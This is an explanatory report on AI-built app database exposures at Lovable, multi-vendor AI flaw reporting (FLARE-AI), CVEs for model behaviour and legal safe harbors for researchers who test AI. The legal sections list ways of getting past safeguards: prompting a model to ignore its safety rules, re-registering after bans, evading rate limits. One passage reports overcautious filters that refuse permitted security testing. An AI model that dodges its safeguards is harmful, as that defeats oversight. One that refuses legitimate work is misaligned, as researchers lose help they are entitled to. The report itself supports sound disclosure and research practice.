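Accounts differ on who made the flaw public. The Stack attributes the report to the X user @weezerOSINT, and Sifted to an anonymous Lovable user. SoftwareSeni's *Lovable's 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability* identifies @weezerOSINT as Matt Palmer, but none of the other accounts support this and Lovable names nobody. The article seems to confuse this case with the 2025 one.

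Several headlines gave 48 days, counted from a report that @weezerOSINT dates to 3 March. By Lovable's dates, the flaw was open for 76 days, 57 of them after the first report.

It is also unclear whether Lovable had already partly fixed the flaw. @weezerOSINT compared two projects by the same developer and found that one created in April was closed while an older one was open. The researcher concluded that Lovable had fixed the flaw for new projects and left the old ones exposed, and The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026) repeats this as fact. But the test result also fits a simpler explanation. According to Lovable, new projects had been private by default since November, and the accident affected only public ones.

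### What a central fix can reach

Lovable's repair in 2026 took two hours because one permission system controlled access to every project and customers did not have to install anything. The company could also make old public projects private and start working out which ones strangers had viewed. However, the reports had taken 57 days to reach someone who could act on them.

Central control had also caused the exposure, because one faulty change undid a fix from 11 months earlier and opened all the public projects at once. The databases behind generated applications are separate, so no single change at Lovable could close them all or have opened them all in a day.

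After the two-hour repair, anyone who had copied a password or key from a conversation still had it, and only the project's owner could replace it. Owners therefore needed to hear about the exposure even though it had ended.

In the 2025 case, the owners had to do almost all of the work. Correcting Lovable's generator would have protected only applications generated afterwards. For each existing application, somebody had to decide which data were private, write suitable rules and check that the application still worked. Supabase could not simply have turned on row-level security everywhere, because PostgreSQL blocks ordinary users' queries to a table that has the feature on but no rules. The restaurant's menu would have disappeared from its site along with the exposed orders.

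Lovable could at least have warned the owners. Two outsiders had found 170 exposed projects in about a day, and Lovable had better information about its own customers than they did. A useful warning would have told each owner which table was open and how to close it. In a statement, Palmer called on Lovable to notify users and said it had not meaningfully done so by 29 May.

The statement does not mention the researchers trying to contact the owners of the 170 projects. That would have been difficult, since they would have needed an address for each owner, and a stranger's email about a security problem can look like a scam. Reporting only to the companies was reasonable at first. But once several weeks had passed without an answer, it would have been worth contacting at least the owners whose sites exposed the most sensitive data.

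### When to publish, and what counts as fixed

Researchers usually keep a flaw private until a fix is out, but fixing the generator leaves the applications it has already built open to attack. If researchers wait until every affected application is safe, they will never publish, because some owners have abandoned their sites and others will ignore the warning.

Researchers should instead publish a fixed time after the company has warned the owners it can reach. The company should still have a deadline for sending those warnings. If it misses the deadline, researchers should publish anyway, as Palmer and his colleagues did, because publication may then be the only warning anyone gets. Publication is a poor substitute for a personal message, since the owner of a small website is unlikely to read the CVE catalogue. Even then, the list of exposed sites should stay private, because owners need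 to know only about their own sites and a full list would mostly help attackers.

A longer silence would have achieved little in this case. The other engineer found the flaw within weeks of Palmer's first email, and there is no sign that he knew about the email. The advice to check row-level security could have gone out in March, without details of the attack. That advice would have given attackers a hint, but many owners could have used it straight away.

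The problem continued after publication. In 2026, the German security company Crissy Field examined 159,041 Lovable projects. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 (71%) returned database records without a login, and 7,403 (21%) exposed readable email addresses, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* (2026). The 71% figure overstates the danger because many of the records may be menus and other public content. The 21% figure is closer to a count of real leaks. The researchers also found more than 1,000 passport records in one database.

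These results cannot show whether Lovable's generator has improved since 2025, because they do not separate applications built before and after Palmer's report. Tangermann reported in *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With "Vibe Coding"* (2025) that Lovable said in May 2025 it had become "significantly better at building secure apps". The company could test that claim by comparing applications built before and after a particular change. To see how many owners had repaired their sites, someone would have to scan the same 170 projects again.

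The CVE entry reflects this uncertainty poorly. An entry normally lists the affected versions of a product so that users know whether to update. This one lists Lovable "through 2025-04-15", which suggests that applications built after that date are safe. But the timeline shows no repair on 15 April. Palmer's advisory gives that date for the formal report and warns that later projects may also have the flaw. The advisory is not entirely clear either, because it lists no fixed version but its timeline records a patch on 24 April, the day Lovable released the scan.

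The entry also carries the label "exclusively hosted service", which is meant for products that run only on the supplier's systems, so their users usually have nothing to install. The label suits Lovable's generator, but it could mislead the owner of an exposed database, who has to make the repair. The severity score of 9.3 out of 10 could also mislead, because the harm depends on what each application stores.

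The question of whether a flaw like this is fixed needs at least two separate answers. Customers starting a new project need to know since when the generator has produced safe settings, and whether anyone still tests for the flaw, since the 2026 incident showed that a later change can undo a repair. Owners of older projects need to know whether theirs are still exposed. Lovable could answer both by regularly scanning its customers' applications, telling each owner the result and publishing only the totals.

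## Reporting a flaw that several models share

Palmer and Low knew which company to write to because every exposed site they found came from Lovable. A researcher who finds the same flaw in code from three developers' models has to write to all three companies. Each has its own reporting form and its own view of what counts as a flaw, and the researcher can't rely on any of them to tell the others.

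*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that would replace these separate reports with one. The name is short for "Flaw Reporting for AI". Some of the researchers work for organisations that would receive the reports, including Google and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders and vendors deal with software vulnerabilities.

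The system builds on a proposal that several of the same researchers made in 2025, which Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises. The proposal asked each AI company to publish a disclosure policy, promise not to take legal action against outside evaluators, and provide a form that evaluators could use to report flaws anonymously and discuss them with the company. FLARE-AI is an attempt to connect the companies' reporting channels.

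### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define a vulnerability in the same words as a hazard, but "hazard" is the term safety engineers use, and "vulnerability" is the term security professionals use for software.

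A model's tendency to write sign-up pages with a weak password hash would be a flaw. It would also be a vulnerability, because it may lead to an incident in which a thief steals a database and recovers the passwords.

The word "implicit" matters because a developer could reply that it never promised secure code. An earlier definition would have made that reply easier. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defined a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and insecure code is to be expected from a model that learned from insecure public code.

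### Twelve systems and five problems

Before designing FLARE-AI, the researchers compared 12 prominent reporting systems. Four were company forms, one from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI. The others came from security bodies such as CERT/CC and the US agency CISA, and from groups that collect reports of AI failures, such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). The OECD's system is a framework that some governments use internally, so the public can use at most 11 of the 12.

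Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations to improve the design. The consultation was not a representative survey, and 12 of the 14 academics came from universities where some of the researchers work.

The comparison and the consultation revealed five problems. The first is that people can't find the right channel or tell what will happen to their report. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, 9 have a route to public disclosure, and 8 coordinate with other organisations. Smaller companies may have no channel. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered none.

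The second problem is that reporting systems differ in scope. Some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and their classification schemes are incompatible. A reporter may have to read several policies to learn whether any system accepts a finding.

The third problem is the information each system collects. The forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (one from MITRE, which manages the CVE catalogue). A long form helps the recipient decide which reports are urgent but discourages people from reporting. Most forms still lack separate fields for details that developers say they need, such as the model's version.

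The fourth problem matters most for a shared flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Advice on how to do so already existed in a playbook CISA published in January 2025, which covers how companies can report and share details of security threats to AI models, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025).

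The last problem, which has little to do with code, is that possessing some kinds of evidence, such as child sexual abuse material, can be a crime. A researcher could therefore break the law by attaching such evidence to a report. Few of the systems give any guidance on this.

### One report in eight steps

Suppose a researcher asks three models, one each from developers A, B and C, to write a sign-up page 50 times each. A's model uses a weak password hash in 30 of its pages, B's in 20 and C's in 10. She repeats the test in A's coding app, which gives the model extra instructions, and the count for A's model drops from 30 to 5.

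FLARE-AI has eight steps. In the first, she answers that the flaw has not already caused harm, that someone with bad intent could use it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. The first answer is partly a guess, because she can't know whether anyone has broken into a site that one of these models wrote. FLARE-AI uses the first two answers to sort reports into four types, and hers would presumably be a vulnerability report.

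In the second step, she enters the affected systems and can add her contact details. For each system, she should record the version and how she accessed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that the name "Claude" alone is not specific enough. It covers several models, versions and modes, which people use through a website, through an API (a direct connection for programs) or inside another company's product.

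If she left out the access route, A's engineers might test the flaw in their coding app, see it in only 5 of 50 pages and close the report. The route also suggests where to look for a remedy, since something in the app seems to prevent most of the bad pages. Flood found a similar difference between GPT-5.4 used directly and GPT-5.4 used through OpenAI's Codex app. The version matters because developers often replace hosted models without users noticing. An engineer who gets a different result from a newer version can't tell whether the flaw is gone or the report was wrong.

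The report format works better for a flaw in one model than for one that several models share. Longpre and colleagues' sample report has a list for the affected systems but only one entry for how common the flaw is. The researcher's rates are 60%, 40% and 20%, so she would have to explain them in the description. Some of the academics Longpre and colleagues consulted were also unsure whether to select every affected model separately.

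In steps three to seven, the researcher chooses the kinds of harm the flaw could cause and rates its severity separately for individuals and for society. Separate ratings are useful for a shared coding flaw, which may do little damage on one small site but a great deal across thousands.

She then describes the flaw and can name the policies it may violate. She can also suggest a cause, although several academics objected that outsiders rarely know whether the training data or a product's hidden instructions caused it. She attaches her prompts, counts and sample pages so that others can repeat the test. The counts matter because one clean page from A's model would not show that the model lacks the flaw.

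She also states whether she has published the flaw or plans to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google collected it.

In the eighth step, she downloads the report as a file that recipients' software can read, and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI preselects developers, coordinators and databases that fit the report. She should check this list, because some of the databases are public and an attacker could learn from her prompts and counts which models are likely to produce the flaw. The design limits this risk by giving full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

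The paper does not name package registries or library maintainers among the recipients, even though the registry is best able to help when the flaw is an invented package name.

### What one submission saves

If A, B and C were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the researcher also wanted to inform CERT/CC and AVID, she would currently have to fill out five forms.

| Form | Required fields | All fields |
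|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (security form) | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 |
| All five | 36–37 | 62–87 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

One report would therefore save her from filling in about 30 required fields. The time saved is harder to judge, because she could copy much of the text from one form to the next. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more, but gives no measurements. A report with only the six required fields filled in might also lead all five recipients to ask follow-up questions.

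The recipients save less work, because each still has to assess the report. A bad report also wastes more people's time when the system sends it to many organisations. This is a serious concern because AI-invented flaws are already reaching the CVE catalogue. Security researchers warned during the consultation that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software to detect them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper access controls, people could abuse the distribution system.

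Most of the saving is still hypothetical. When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes users submitting reports to developers, government agencies and databases, which makes the system sound more complete than its builders say it is.

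Neither the paper nor the launch post gives the number of real reports filed or an example of a flaw that a developer fixed as a result. In trials before the release, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. These trials exposed confusing terms and missing options but could not show whether reports lead to repairs.

### Whether companies accept reports of insecure code

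Even if a report reaches the right company, the company may consider the flaw out of scope. *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, written by Google employees and published in Dark Reading, sets out Google's 2023 bug bounty rules. Google paid for reports of certain attacks on its AI products, but it directed reports of "hallucinations" or factual errors in a user's own session to a separate channel, without a bounty. Those rules are no longer current, but Longpre and colleagues, who last consulted Google's form in January 2026, describe a similar division between the two kinds of report.

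OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) likewise excludes hallucinations and other model behaviour, and directs AI safety reports to separate channels. The policy governs CVEs, while rewards have separate rules. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's bug bounty focuses on security flaws in ChatGPT and its API. Anthropic's public form covers security vulnerabilities in its models and services, but the model-safety bounty it launched in 2024 was invitation-only.

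None of these documents mentions insecure generated code, so the question is open for all three companies. A company could treat a weak password hash like a hallucination, since the user asked for a page and got a poor answer without anyone attacking the company. But unlike a factual error, which mostly misleads the person who asked, a weak hash endangers everyone who later signs up on the site. Google's 2023 rules excluded wrong outputs that posed no compelling attack scenario, but stealing a database of badly protected passwords is a familiar attack.

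The report could also go unhandled if the security team calls it a problem with the model's output and the team for harmful content sees only an ordinary web page. The companies could prevent this by stating which team handles recurring flaws in generated code, even if they pay no reward for them. Until they do, researchers should ask whether such a flaw qualifies for a bounty before counting on one.

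### When a model's behaviour can receive a CVE

A CVE identifier would give three developers and their customers one name for the flaw. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that results from an exploitable weakness and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A sign-up page with a weak hash could meet this definition. It is less clear whether the model that wrote the page does, because an attacker exploits the page without interacting with the model.

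In January 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard that a working group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should receive CVEs. That October, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook that covered attacks that hide instructions in a model's input and bugs in how software loads model files. The working group stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The final playbook does not seem to have appeared, and CERT/CC does not seem to have published its own rule on model behaviour.

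NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer. It proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users fix it. Its one possible exception is a model that an attacker has corrupted through its training data.

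A shared flaw would probably fail NVIDIA's second test, because if models from three developers all write the weak hash, the flaw is not specific to any of them. The test therefore excludes a flaw for being widespread, which is also what makes it dangerous in a monoculture. NVIDIA's objection still matters in practice, since a CVE is supposed to identify what people should update, and updating a model does not repair existing pages.

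NVIDIA's alternative is to record the flaw in the surrounding application, where someone can fix it. With generated code, however, the model wrote the application, and the application's owner will rarely request a CVE. A CVE for the product that generates the applications is possible, as the disputed Lovable entry shows, but harder to get for hosted products. OpenAI generally reserves CVEs for software it distributes and does not assign them to problems on its own servers, where its hosted models run.

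The CVE Program's newer *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for AI companies that find bugs in software products, and does not cover the behaviour of their models. Participants must identify the product by its repository or download and give the affected versions as precisely as possible. That would be difficult for a flaw that three hosted models share and that varies with how users access them.

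AVID may be a better place for such an entry. It accepts vulnerabilities and hazards in any AI system, and FLARE-AI can produce reports in its format. An AVID entry could give a shared flaw one name without implying that users can remove it by installing an update. But fewer security teams would probably see it, because their tools and routines are built around CVEs.

### A common date and a duty to act

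The finder of a flaw in one company's model can agree on a publication date with that company, but if models from companies A, B and C share the flaw, whoever publishes first ends the private period for all three. If A corrects its model after 30 days and announces the fix, attackers learn what to look for in code from B's and C's models. If everyone waits for the slowest company, owners of existing pages get no warning in the meantime.

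OpenAI asks reporters not to share details of vulnerabilities covered by its CVE policy while it works on a fix. Read literally, this request would stop a researcher from telling the other two developers about a flaw that their models also have.

FLARE-AI records when the reporter intends to publish but does not commit the recipients to a date. CERT/CC has experience with this problem, and Carnegie Mellon researchers have published Vultron, a protocol for disclosures that involve several vendors. The reporter could sensibly give every developer the same date at the start and let a coordinator such as CERT/CC decide on any extension. The coordinator does not compete with the developers and can see whether one of them is simply slow.

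The publication date should be soon. Kordonsky and colleagues' study showed that attackers can easily find a shared coding flaw, so a long delay mainly keeps the owners of existing pages uninformed. On that date, the researcher can publish the rates and explain how to check a page for the flaw.

Participation in FLARE-AI is voluntary, and no recipient has to act on a report. The system also does not handle legally required reports. Laws such as the EU AI Act are beginning to make companies report incidents, but a recurring coding flaw that has not yet caused known harm is not an incident. A developer could also decide that the weak hash is the user's responsibility, as Lovable did with the security of its customers' databases.

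The organisers of a large test at the DEF CON 32 security conference handled such disagreements by giving participants documents stating what a model was for and having an independent panel rule on disputed reports. FLARE-AI has no such panel. It also stores no reports by default, which protects unpublished flaws from theft but leaves no central record of who received a warning and ignored it. A researcher can partly make up for this by keeping a timeline, as Palmer did, and publishing each developer's response with the flaw.

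## Legal protection for researchers who test AI models

A developer that dislikes a report can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, and FLARE-AI offers no protection against either. Two years before FLARE-AI, some of the people behind it had proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to offer two safe harbors, which are promises that protect good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024).

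Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under US computer-crime law and waive any contract terms that forbid it. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

With that promise alone, the company could still close her account. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for such research. It would let an independent body review applications for access, let researchers appeal suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed wrongly. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

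In return for legal protection, researchers would have to test only the systems a company's policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt systems, destroy data or deliberately look at other people's data. A researcher who came across such data by accident would have to stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

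### Evidence that company terms deterred research

Longpre and colleagues based their case on the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited common ways of testing a model, such as trying to get round its safety rules. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary.

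Some companies already had safe harbors for security research, but these covered traditional problems such as break-ins to other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers couldn't know whether they were protected until the company had decided.

Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, but they describe only one case in any detail. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, without giving a reason after he showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. The researchers note that such suspensions come without refunds and soon cost hundreds of dollars.

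This is good evidence that companies suspended researchers, but weaker evidence of how many others they deterred. The claims about deterrence come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who wanted the rules to change. The authors acknowledge that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they may have missed the people the terms discouraged most. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

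After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) still found that no major developer protected outside evaluation comprehensively. In March 2026, OpenAI began accepting reports of serious abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Google's policy on the use of its generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

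These changes make it easier to report a flaw. But paying for reports doesn't commit a company to keeping the researcher's account open, and a researcher studying generated code may need thousands of answers from that account before having anything to report.

### What US law forbids

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a computer's owner can sue.

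In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowly interpreted what it means to "exceed" authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not violated the Act, because he had permission to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who asks a model a forbidden question has probably breached a contract but not committed a computer crime. Some risk remains, because the court did not decide whether a contract alone can set the limits of someone's access.

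The following year, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

The policy does not stop companies from suing or states from applying their own computer-crime laws, and a later administration can withdraw it without asking Congress. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, also said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI systems but had not received that guidance as of January 2026. Anyone planning to rely on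 the policy should check the current text.

Studies of insecure generated code fit the department's definition better than studies of biased answers, for example, because they concern security. They still do not fit it perfectly, because the researcher accesses the AI company's computer to look for flaws in a program that will run somewhere else.

The other important law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company could try to argue that a model's safety rules are such a measure. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it refused one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

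The reason for the refusal helped researchers. According to Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office concluded that section 1201 does not apply to three common techniques, so they needed no exemption:

- writing prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests

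Geiger and Chopra are not neutral, because the Hacking Policy Council, whose campaign they describe, had asked for this clarification. But they also point out that it is not an exemption and does not cover other laws. Opening a new account after a ban almost certainly breaches the company's terms, and it could also breach the CFAA, since a ban looks like a withdrawal of authorisation. Breaking encryption to study a model probably still violates section 1201 if the research is not about security.

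That was still the position in late 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office had started its next review, and any exemptions it renews would run from October 2027 to October 2030. It published a notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office uses such a notice to request comments before it makes any decision.

Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, examined ten AI bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none either restricts researchers or protects them. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They place duties on large AI developers.

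Most of the bills require developers to guard against catastrophic cyberattacks. Disclose.io worries that this gives companies another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test a system. It presents this as an inference and acknowledges that companies refused such requests before the bills existed. Overcautious filters do affect research on generated code, as Anthropic's did in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*.

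Connecticut's law handles permitted testing best. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised, or goes beyond what was authorised, and damages data or a system, so a test with the owner's permission is not an attack. But the definition only excludes permitted tests from the risks a developer must plan for. The developer may still refuse to help with those tests.

### Protection in the EU and the UK

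EU countries differ in how they treat researchers. A 2013 directive requires all of them but Denmark to punish unauthorised access to computer systems, apart from minor cases. The NIS2 directive of 2022 encourages but does not require EU countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers. Belgium has gone further than most. Since 2023, its law has protected people who test a system without permission if they mean no harm, do no more than they need to, and report quickly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's consent before they publish.

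The closest European counterpart to the 2024 proposal is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against approved outside evaluators who meet its conditions. The code concerns large-scale risks, so it would probably not protect a researcher who uses an ordinary account to count weak password hashes in AI-generated code.

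In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. The act still had no defence for good-faith research in December 2025, when the government said it was looking at adding one.

### HackerOne's safe harbor

With a general legal rule unlikely, HackerOne wrote a standard promise for companies to adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, and made it available to its customers on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It had offered a standard promise for ordinary security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, since 2022.

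A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits to much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted from a legal safe harbor. The company gives good-faith research a limited exemption from any conflicting terms of service. It will not sue researchers for this work or report them to the authorities, even if they bypass its technical protections. If someone else takes legal action against them, the company will confirm on request that they acted in good faith, as far as it has the information to do so.

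The definition of good-faith AI research follows the Justice Department's but covers more. It includes testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so researchers don't have to prove that a model's tendency to generate weak hashes is a vulnerability in the usual sense. The research must avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results mainly to make the AI system or its users safer. Researchers may be acting in bad faith if they demand payment before revealing a flaw, cause needless damage, take sensitive data or copy the system to build a competing product.

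The safe harbor covers only research reported to the company, and only while the company's programme is active. It therefore does not protect a researcher who publishes without telling the company. If Kordonsky and colleagues notified none of the companies whose models they tested, the safe harbor would not have covered their study even if all the companies had adopted it.

The statement also does not explicitly promise to keep accounts open. An exemption from the terms of service should make a suspension harder to justify, but an automatic system may suspend an account before anyone looks at the research. There is no equivalent of the appeals process that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

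The statement also does not say who decides whether research was in good faith. Separate guidance from HackerOne says that the company should not decide alone, that it cannot withdraw the protection afterwards, and that the two sides should look to best practices if they disagree. This is fairer than the "sole discretion" that Anthropic and Meta claimed in 2024, but a researcher could take a dispute only to a court.

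HackerOne puts a badge on the page of each programme that adopts the AI safe harbor. It named no adopters at the launch and does not seem to have published a list since. The launch announcement mentions Anthropic and several other large organisations, but only as HackerOne customers, and does not indicate that they have adopted the safe harbor.

Adoption of the older safe harbor is a rough guide to how widely companies might adopt the new one. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older one in 171 of 590 programmes (29%), about three and a half years after its launch. The source is weak because pwnkit makes an automated hacking tool and because its audit, dated 6 May, describes an 11 May rule change as already made. Companies may also adopt the AI version more slowly, since they have to opt in to it, while HackerOne turns on the older one by default for new programmes.

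The safe harbor works by giving permission, so it binds only the companies that adopt it. A company can authorise access to its own systems and waive its own right to sue, but it cannot do either for another company or for the owner of a website that its model helped to build.

### Two researchers

Suppose Anna pays for an account with an AI company, has its model write the code for 1,000 online shops, blogs and dashboards, and publishes a table of the flaws that recur. Ben takes a similar table and sends requests to 1,000 live applications belonging to strangers to see how many have those flaws.

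Anna uses the AI company's computers with its permission, so a claim against her under the CFAA would be difficult. She asks for ordinary programs and doesn't bypass any protection, so section 1201 is barely relevant. She can run and attack the finished programs on her own computer without anyone's permission.

Her main concern is her contract with the AI company. Asking the model for a blog doesn't break any content rules, but the company may limit automated use or the number of requests. If she asks the model to write an attack to confirm that a flaw is real, she may also break a rule against producing malicious code. The most likely penalty is losing her account. Once the study is finished, that would be a nuisance, or a serious problem if she needs the account for other work. If she runs an open-weight model on her own machine, she has no account to lose, but she should still read the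 licence.

If Anna used a coding product that offers several companies' models, as Kordonsky and colleagues did with Cursor, the product's terms would apply, and the model developers' terms might too. A safe harbor from one of these companies would not prevent another from closing her account.

Anna should also check Anthropic's disclosure policy before publishing. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to the public or any third party without notice from the company, though it says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. It is unclear whether a flaw in generated code counts as a vulnerability under this policy. If it does, Anna would have to agree with Anthropic on when she can tell other developers whose models have the same flaw.

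Ben is in a much weaker position, because he has no permission to test any of the 1,000 applications. Palmer and Low were in the same position when they scanned sites built with Lovable. A promise from the model's developer or from the company whose product built the sites would not help Ben.

The researcher's risk under the CFAA depends on what he does. Anyone may open a public home page. If he asks a database for records that its owner plainly meant to keep private, he can argue that the owner put up no barrier, but he can't be sure a court would agree. Adding or changing a record, as the researchers did on Linkable, is much harder to defend. If he is careful, the Justice Department's policy should protect him from federal charges, but any owner could still sue or complain to the state. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a reporter whom the state of Missouri threatened to sue in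 2021 for pointing out a flaw in a state website.

If the applications are in other countries, their laws may apply to Ben too. Under the UK's act, his liability would depend on whether he knew his access was unauthorised, and good intentions would not be a defence. If he downloads the names or addresses of people in the EU, he may also have to comply with EU data protection law.

Some owners give permission in advance. GitHub, for example, treats research that follows its bug-bounty policy as authorised under the CFAA and the DMCA. But these policies set conditions. IBM does not authorise tests that impair access to a system or take data from it, and pwnkit counted 131 HackerOne programmes that prohibit automated tools and only two that explicitly allow them. Most owners of small AI-generated websites have probably never considered writing a policy.

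| | Anna: 1,000 generated programs | Ben: 1,000 live applications |
|---|---|---|
| Whose computers | The AI company's, then her own | Those of the owners and their hosting companies |
| Contract | The terms of the AI company and any coding product she uses | The terms of each site and its host |
| CFAA | Low risk, because she has permission to use the model | Real risk, which grows if he reads private data or changes records |
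| Section 1201 | Low risk, even if she gets round the model's safety rules | Low risk if nothing blocks his requests, higher if he defeats a protection |
| Who can protect her or him | The AI company and the maker of the coding product | Each owner, and sometimes the host |
| Most likely harm | A closed account | A complaint, a legal threat or a lawsuit |

Ben could reduce these risks by asking owners for permission, though he would have fewer applications to test and they would probably be better maintained. He could also build new applications with the same product, fill them with invented data and test those, if the company hosting them agrees. This would show what the product generates now but not how many real sites are exposed. If he tests strangers' sites, he should check only whether data are exposed, without copying any, and tell the owner.

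US computer-crime law mostly protects computers from people who lack permission to use them, and does little to control what people learn from computers they may use. The legal risks of the two projects therefore don't match how much each could help attackers. Ben would face more legal risk than Anna even if he only used his results to warn the owners. Anna's table could help an attacker choose what to test on sites she has never seen, but publishing it carries little legal risk, so the decision about what to publish is largely hers.

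### Whether attackers could claim protection

Under the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose, protection depends on what people do, so attackers could not qualify just by calling themselves researchers. This argument draws on an earlier proposal for research on social media. A court or company would examine the conduct afterwards, and anyone who had sold a flaw, stolen data or never reported anything would have broken the rules and could not claim the protection.

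This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbor. A lawsuit comes after the event, when there is evidence of what the person did, so a false claim of good faith would not protect an attacker who had used a flaw against somebody. The safe harbor also leaves criminal law in place. Fear that an AI company would sue for breach of contract has probably deterred few attackers.

Rules that judge researchers by their conduct can still be hard to apply, because good faith also depends on purpose. Palmer worked for a competitor of Lovable, and an unfriendly company could have said he wanted to embarrass it. Under such rules, his employer alone should not have disqualified him. His early public post about Linkable and the record the researchers added to the site would have been better arguments against him.

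The reply works less well for the technical safe harbor. A company has to decide whether to suspend an account while someone is using it, and by then Anna and an attacker may have sent the same prompts. They differ in what they do with the answers, which the company cannot see. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two apart at little cost to the company is the hard part.

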